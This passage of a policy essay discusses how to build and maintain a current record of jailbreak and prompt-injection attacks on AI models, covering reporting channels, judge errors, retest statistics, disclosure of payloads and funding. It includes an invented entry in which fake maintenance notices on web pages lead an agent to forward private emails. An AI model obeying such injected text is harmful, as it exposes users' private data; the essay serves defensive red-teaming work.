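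If an AI model finds a flaw in a coding agent's harness, Gold Eagle could handle it like any other software flaw. Gold Eagle is not meant for jailbreaks that people find in chatbots, and it does not replace the existing channels for reporting incidents or flaws that people find without AI.

Participation is voluntary, so legal protection matters. A 2015 law shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but as of early September 2026, it was due to expire at the end of that month. The law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the law or a contract would cover what they planned to share. Even with the law in force, it may be unclear whether a jailbreak that produces dangerous text counts as a cyber threat, as stolen passwords do.

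AI developers also have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is well suited to exchanging jailbreaks because members can test them on their own models immediately. Because the exchange is private, outsiders can't judge how much members share or how quickly they act on it. Small companies that build agents on the members' models may never receive warnings about these attacks.

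The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes such harm therefore does not count, even if it works on many models.

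## What would a record of attacks need to contain to stay current?

To stay current, a record of attacks would have to list the exact systems testers tried each attack on, how often it worked, how they measured that, and when they last checked. MITRE ATLAS names techniques, and CVE records list the affected versions of a product, but neither includes success rates. When a model changes, testers would also have to repeat their tests and write new payloads, because a model that resists all the old ones may still be vulnerable to the same technique.

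### How a record goes wrong

A record can name a technique without identifying the systems it works on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. In most of them, reporters enter only the model's name or put other details in a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version and how the reporter accessed it. People use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside products such as Cursor, so a report that "Claude" is vulnerable could refer to any of these.

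Attacks also go by inconsistent names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found 29 names for the suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. A record that treated these names as separate attacks would overcount attacks and split the evidence about one attack across several entries.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the judge, and the choice of judge can even change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same answers from two Llama models under a suffix attack. Llama 3's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judge that produced the 1.9% figure rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, while the one that produced the 7.7% figure rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. When one of the researchers labelled the answers by hand, the models hardly differed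 (4.2% and 5.0%).

The measured attack success rate also depends on the score that counts as a success. With one judge, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when the researchers required a score of 5 out of 5 instead of 3.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Suppose the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

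t · α + f · (1 − α).

In one example, an attack works half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

The exact model version can matter even when two models have the same design and training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models from 75 separate runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that came from the same run and differed only in later training, but in only 27% of pairs that came from separate runs on the same data.

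A developer who replaces the base model under an existing name could therefore change which attack works best. The old attacks would still be worth testing, because the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. These models had only a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

A record also misleads defenders if it presents attacks that no longer work as current. In *JailMeter*, many older jailbreaks failed on the newer models. Deleting these entries would still be a mistake, since a jailbreak that fails because a model cannot follow its instructions may work on a more capable successor.

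### The fields of a useful entry

Each field in the table helps to prevent a particular mistake.

| Field | Contents | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Technique and ancestry | A standard name, other names in use, and the technique it developed from | Counting one attack several times |
| Shared component | The part the attack exploits, such as a way of loading settings files | Overlooking other products with the same part |
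| Preconditions | What the attacker must control, and what the agent must be allowed to do | Worrying about systems the attack cannot reach |
| Tested systems | Versions of the model and harness, settings, filters and access route | Applying a result to a different product |
| Success rate | Successes, tries, number of payloads, judge, threshold, and the rate without an attack | Comparing rates that measure different things |
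| Reasons for failure | Refusal, misunderstanding, or a block by a filter or the harness | Mistaking a lack of ability for safety |
| Date last retested | A separate date for each system | Treating an old result as current |
| Known defences | What stopped the attack, and whether anyone designed an attack to beat that defence | Relying on a defence that only stops old payloads |
| Evidence of real use | Laboratory result, demonstration on a product, or confirmed attack | Giving every attack the same priority |

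Some attacks need additional fields. An entry for a poisoned document, for example, should include the retriever, the chunk size and the number of passages the model reads. If a flaw lies entirely in the harness and the attack works every time, the entry can list the affected versions instead of a success rate.

The person who finds an attack should not have to fill in all of this. Longpre and colleagues compared forms that ranged from 7 fields, for one of OpenAI's, to 53, for ATLAS. Their own system, FLARE-AI, requires 6 fields and shows others only when relevant. Staff who maintain the record could add the test results later.

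### An invented entry, before and after a model release

Suppose attackers hide false maintenance notices in web pages to make an agent forward private emails. The agent runs in a hypothetical harness called Quill. Testers try each of 30 payloads ten times on every system they test.

| Field | 1 March | 12 May, after the release of Ash 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique and ancestry | False maintenance notice, a form of indirect prompt injection | No change |
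| Shared component | Quill puts web pages and the user's task into one text | No change |
| Preconditions | The agent reads the attacker's page and can send email without approval | No change |
| Ash 2 in Quill 5 | 90 of 300 (30%) | No new test |
| Birch 4 in Quill 5 | 12 of 300 (4%) | No new test |
| Ash 3 in Quill 5 | – | Old payloads: 0 of 300. New payloads: 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Judge | A program that checks whether the agent sent the email | No change |
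| Main reason for failure | The model ignored the notice | Ash 3 warned the user about the old notices |
| Known defences | Approval before each email: 0 of 300 on Ash 2 | No test on Ash 3 |
| Evidence of real use | None known | One company reports an attempt, without confirmation |

The attack is not fixed, even though all the old payloads fail on Ash 3. The technique still works on Ash 3 when testers write new payloads, and customers who still use Ash 2 have the same 30% risk as before. The approval step probably still protects users of Ash 3, since it is part of the harness, but the entry should not include this claim until someone has tested it.

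### How sure can a retest be?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Tries without a success | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

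Zero successes in 300 tries therefore leave a true rate of up to about 1%, which could still be enough for a persistent attacker.

The limit applies only to what the testers sampled. In the invented entry, the 300 tries on Ash 3 used 30 old payloads, so the average success rate of those payloads is probably below 1%. The tries give much weaker evidence about other payloads that use the technique. Even if the 30 were a random sample, up to 9.5% of all such payloads could work reliably on Ash 3. Testers learn more about the technique as a whole by trying 300 different payloads once each than by trying one payload 300 times.

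A judge that misses successes also raises the limit. In Wan and colleagues' study, one widely used classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes a human annotator had found, so it detected about 56% of them. If such a judge found no successes in 300 tries, the true rate could be as high as 1% / 0.56, or about 1.8%. A judge can also count failures as successes. If it does this for 1% of failures, an attack that never works will appear to succeed about three times in 300. When a judge reports only a few successes, testers should read those answers themselves.

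Measuring a change between two versions of a model takes more tries than measuring the success rate on one. If an attack's success falls from 30 in 100 tries to 20 in 100, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the apparent improvement could be chance. With 1,000 tries on each version, the margin is about 4 points.

Testing each payload only once can underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate of attacks on agents rose from 57% to 80% when US government testers repeated them.

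Testers will rarely be able to try every payload on every system. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how statistical models can estimate the difficulty of individual test questions and separate different sources of variation. When results are incomplete, a similar model could help testers tell whether an attack succeeded because the payload was strong or because the target was weak.

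### When to retest, and on which systems

Testers should rerun an attack when a developer releases a new model, changes the harness or adds a filter. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that testers should rerun every attack on a new base model, including those that did poorly on the old one.

Regular tests are also necessary because providers can change a service without announcing it. If a change happens at a random time, a monthly test that is sensitive enough will detect it about two weeks later on average. A small set of prompts might be enough to detect a new base model. Chang and colleagues measured how often models refused 50 jailbreak prompts, using 20 answers per prompt, or about 1,000 in all. From the refusal rates, they could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy. Nobody has shown that this works on commercial services, where filters might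 hide the pattern of refusals.

Testing every attack thoroughly would be impractical. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 distinct attacks, and trying each one 300 times on each of 20 systems would take about 15 million attempts.

Testers could save effort by starting with 20 tries. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, so most of the serious threats would show up quickly. Only attacks with no successes would need the other 280 tries before testers recorded an upper limit of 1% on the success rate.

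Testers could try old payloads on a less resistant model first, since those that fail there will usually fail on a more resistant one. They should still check some of the failures on the more resistant model, because transfer does not depend only on resistance. They should prioritize widely used products and attacks that criminals already use.

### Why old payloads understate the risk

Retesting old payloads shows whether they still work, but not whether someone could adapt the technique. As described earlier, many defences that stopped known attacks failed against new ones designed to beat them.

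A record therefore needs results from people trying to write new attacks. CAISI argues that competitions are particularly valuable for testing models that already resist known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

An entry should also include the attackers' effort, such as the number of people, hours and queries. If ten people find nothing in a week, we can't calculate a limit like the one for 300 independent tries, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have a new idea.

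Comparing competitions over time is difficult for the same reason. If fewer attacks succeed in the second competition, the models may be more resistant or the participants less skilled. Organisers could separate these explanations by including the same older model in every competition. If attacks on the older model also succeeded less often, the new models' resistance would explain less of the drop.

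### Which attacks do existing tests miss?

A record can also become outdated by leaving out new kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues examined this in their 2026 audit of six public benchmarks. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers in a database of research on language-model security, including attacks that work while a model is in use but not those that tamper with training. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and alternative names.

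The researchers then built a taxonomy of 507 types of attack, including 106 that none of the papers mentioned but the researchers knew from other sources or considered possible. The model assigned most of the attacks to types, and human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 assignments correct. The researchers dropped 161 of the 2,521 attacks because they did not fit the taxonomy. Most of these were not really attacks or were outside the study's scope.

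The table shows how many types fall under each combination of goal and method. An asterisk means that at least one of the six benchmarks tests that combination.

| Attacker's goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
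| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disruption of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover only 6 of the 24 combinations. HarmBench and three similar benchmarks test harmful output, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect injection. No benchmark covers attacks that disrupt a service or that act on a model's internals.

Disruption is the more worrying gap for companies that pay for each token. One attack made reasoning models write up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still giving correct answers. A judge that checks only for harmful text would score this attack as a failure, so a record of such attacks needs to include the added cost and delay.

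Counting 6 out of 24 combinations makes coverage look worse than some other measures would. The six combinations contain about 80% of the types in the taxonomy. But the 80% figure overstates coverage, because a benchmark may test only a few of the types in a combination. HarmBench has 18 attack methods for four combinations that contain 364 types. Attacks on model internals also often require access that users of a commercial service don't have.

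The audit's table lists no types of information theft through indirect injection, although two of the benchmarks test for it. In a check of 13 papers, the extraction found 76 of 85 attacks and missed some lesser-known ones, including PoisonedRAG.

The researchers stopped collecting papers on 10 April 2026 and describe the dataset as a snapshot. It provides a common set of names for a record of attacks and shows where tests are missing, but it does not track which attacks still work on current systems.

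### Who should see the payloads?

Testers need exact payloads to repeat an attack, but so do people who want to copy it. Dziemian and colleagues released different parts of their competition data to different groups.

| Recipient | Data |
|---|---|
| The public | 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model, plus the testing software |
| Each participating developer | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models |
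| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the data |

The researchers also offer to run the full set of attacks for others on request.

The rule for public release depends on showing that an attack does not transfer, but one try per model is weak evidence of that. Ten of the 15 models in the reruns were closed. An attack with an independent 10% chance of working on each closed model would fail on all ten about 35% of the time. Ruling out success rates above 1% would take about 300 tries per model for each attack, or 285,000 tries for the 95 attacks across the ten closed models. The published attacks may still work on Qwen, and someone could adapt them to other models.

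There is a good case for wider release. A small company building an agent on a closed model needs attacks that might work on that model, but the public set contains only attacks that failed on closed models. Independent researchers also need the data to check published results.

Even large developers may be told about too few attacks. Attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models. If each developer receives only the attacks that participants found on its own models and on open ones, OpenAI will not get the Claude attacks that work on its models. It would be better to send each developer every attack that works on its models, whichever model it was found on.

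One argument for restricting access to attack details is that many people who would never invent an attack can copy a published one. Publishing a test's payloads can also make the test less useful, because developers may train their models on them. But limiting access does not remove the risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Even success rates published without the payloads could help an attacker choose a technique for a particular product.

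A reasonable compromise would be to publish the technique, the conditions and the test results after giving vendors time to respond. As suggested earlier for withheld jailbreaks, trusted testers could keep the working payloads and run them on small companies' products. This would be slower than public release, and outsiders would have to trust the testers.

### Who could pay for and run it?

Government institutes are well placed to hold the payloads, since CAISI and its British counterpart already have the full competition data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, in which outside experts contribute test data and NIST runs leading models on it without showing the data to developers. A similar arrangement could work for attacks. But a government may change its priorities or cut the budget, and foreign companies may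 not want to send it details of unfixed flaws.

MITRE could maintain the public entries, since it already updates ATLAS monthly. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project that produced automated scripts for trying prompt injection on company chatbots. The scripts let users choose the model, so testers could rerun the same attack after a new release. FLARE-AI could help collect reports, since it can send one report to several developers and coordinators in a machine-readable format. It does not store the reports, so another organisation would have to keep the record.

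AI developers have the easiest access to their models and know when they change them. But if they ran the record alone, they would be judging their own products and could withhold embarrassing results. Outside testers would still need cooperation from developers, who might otherwise close accounts that send attacks. Longpre and colleagues call for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

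The direct costs don't have to be large. The Arena offered $40,000 in prizes, so prizes for four similar competitions a year would cost $160,000. Testing 100 techniques on 20 systems, with 300 tries for each pairing, would take 600,000 runs. If each run cost ten cents, four rounds a year would cost another $240,000. Salaries would add to this, and long agent tasks could cost far more than ten cents each.

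Developers could pay for part of the testing, but if they could stop paying after a bad result, the testers would have a reason to be lenient. Multi-year contracts would reduce that pressure. Banks and other large customers could also contribute, since they need independent results when choosing between products.
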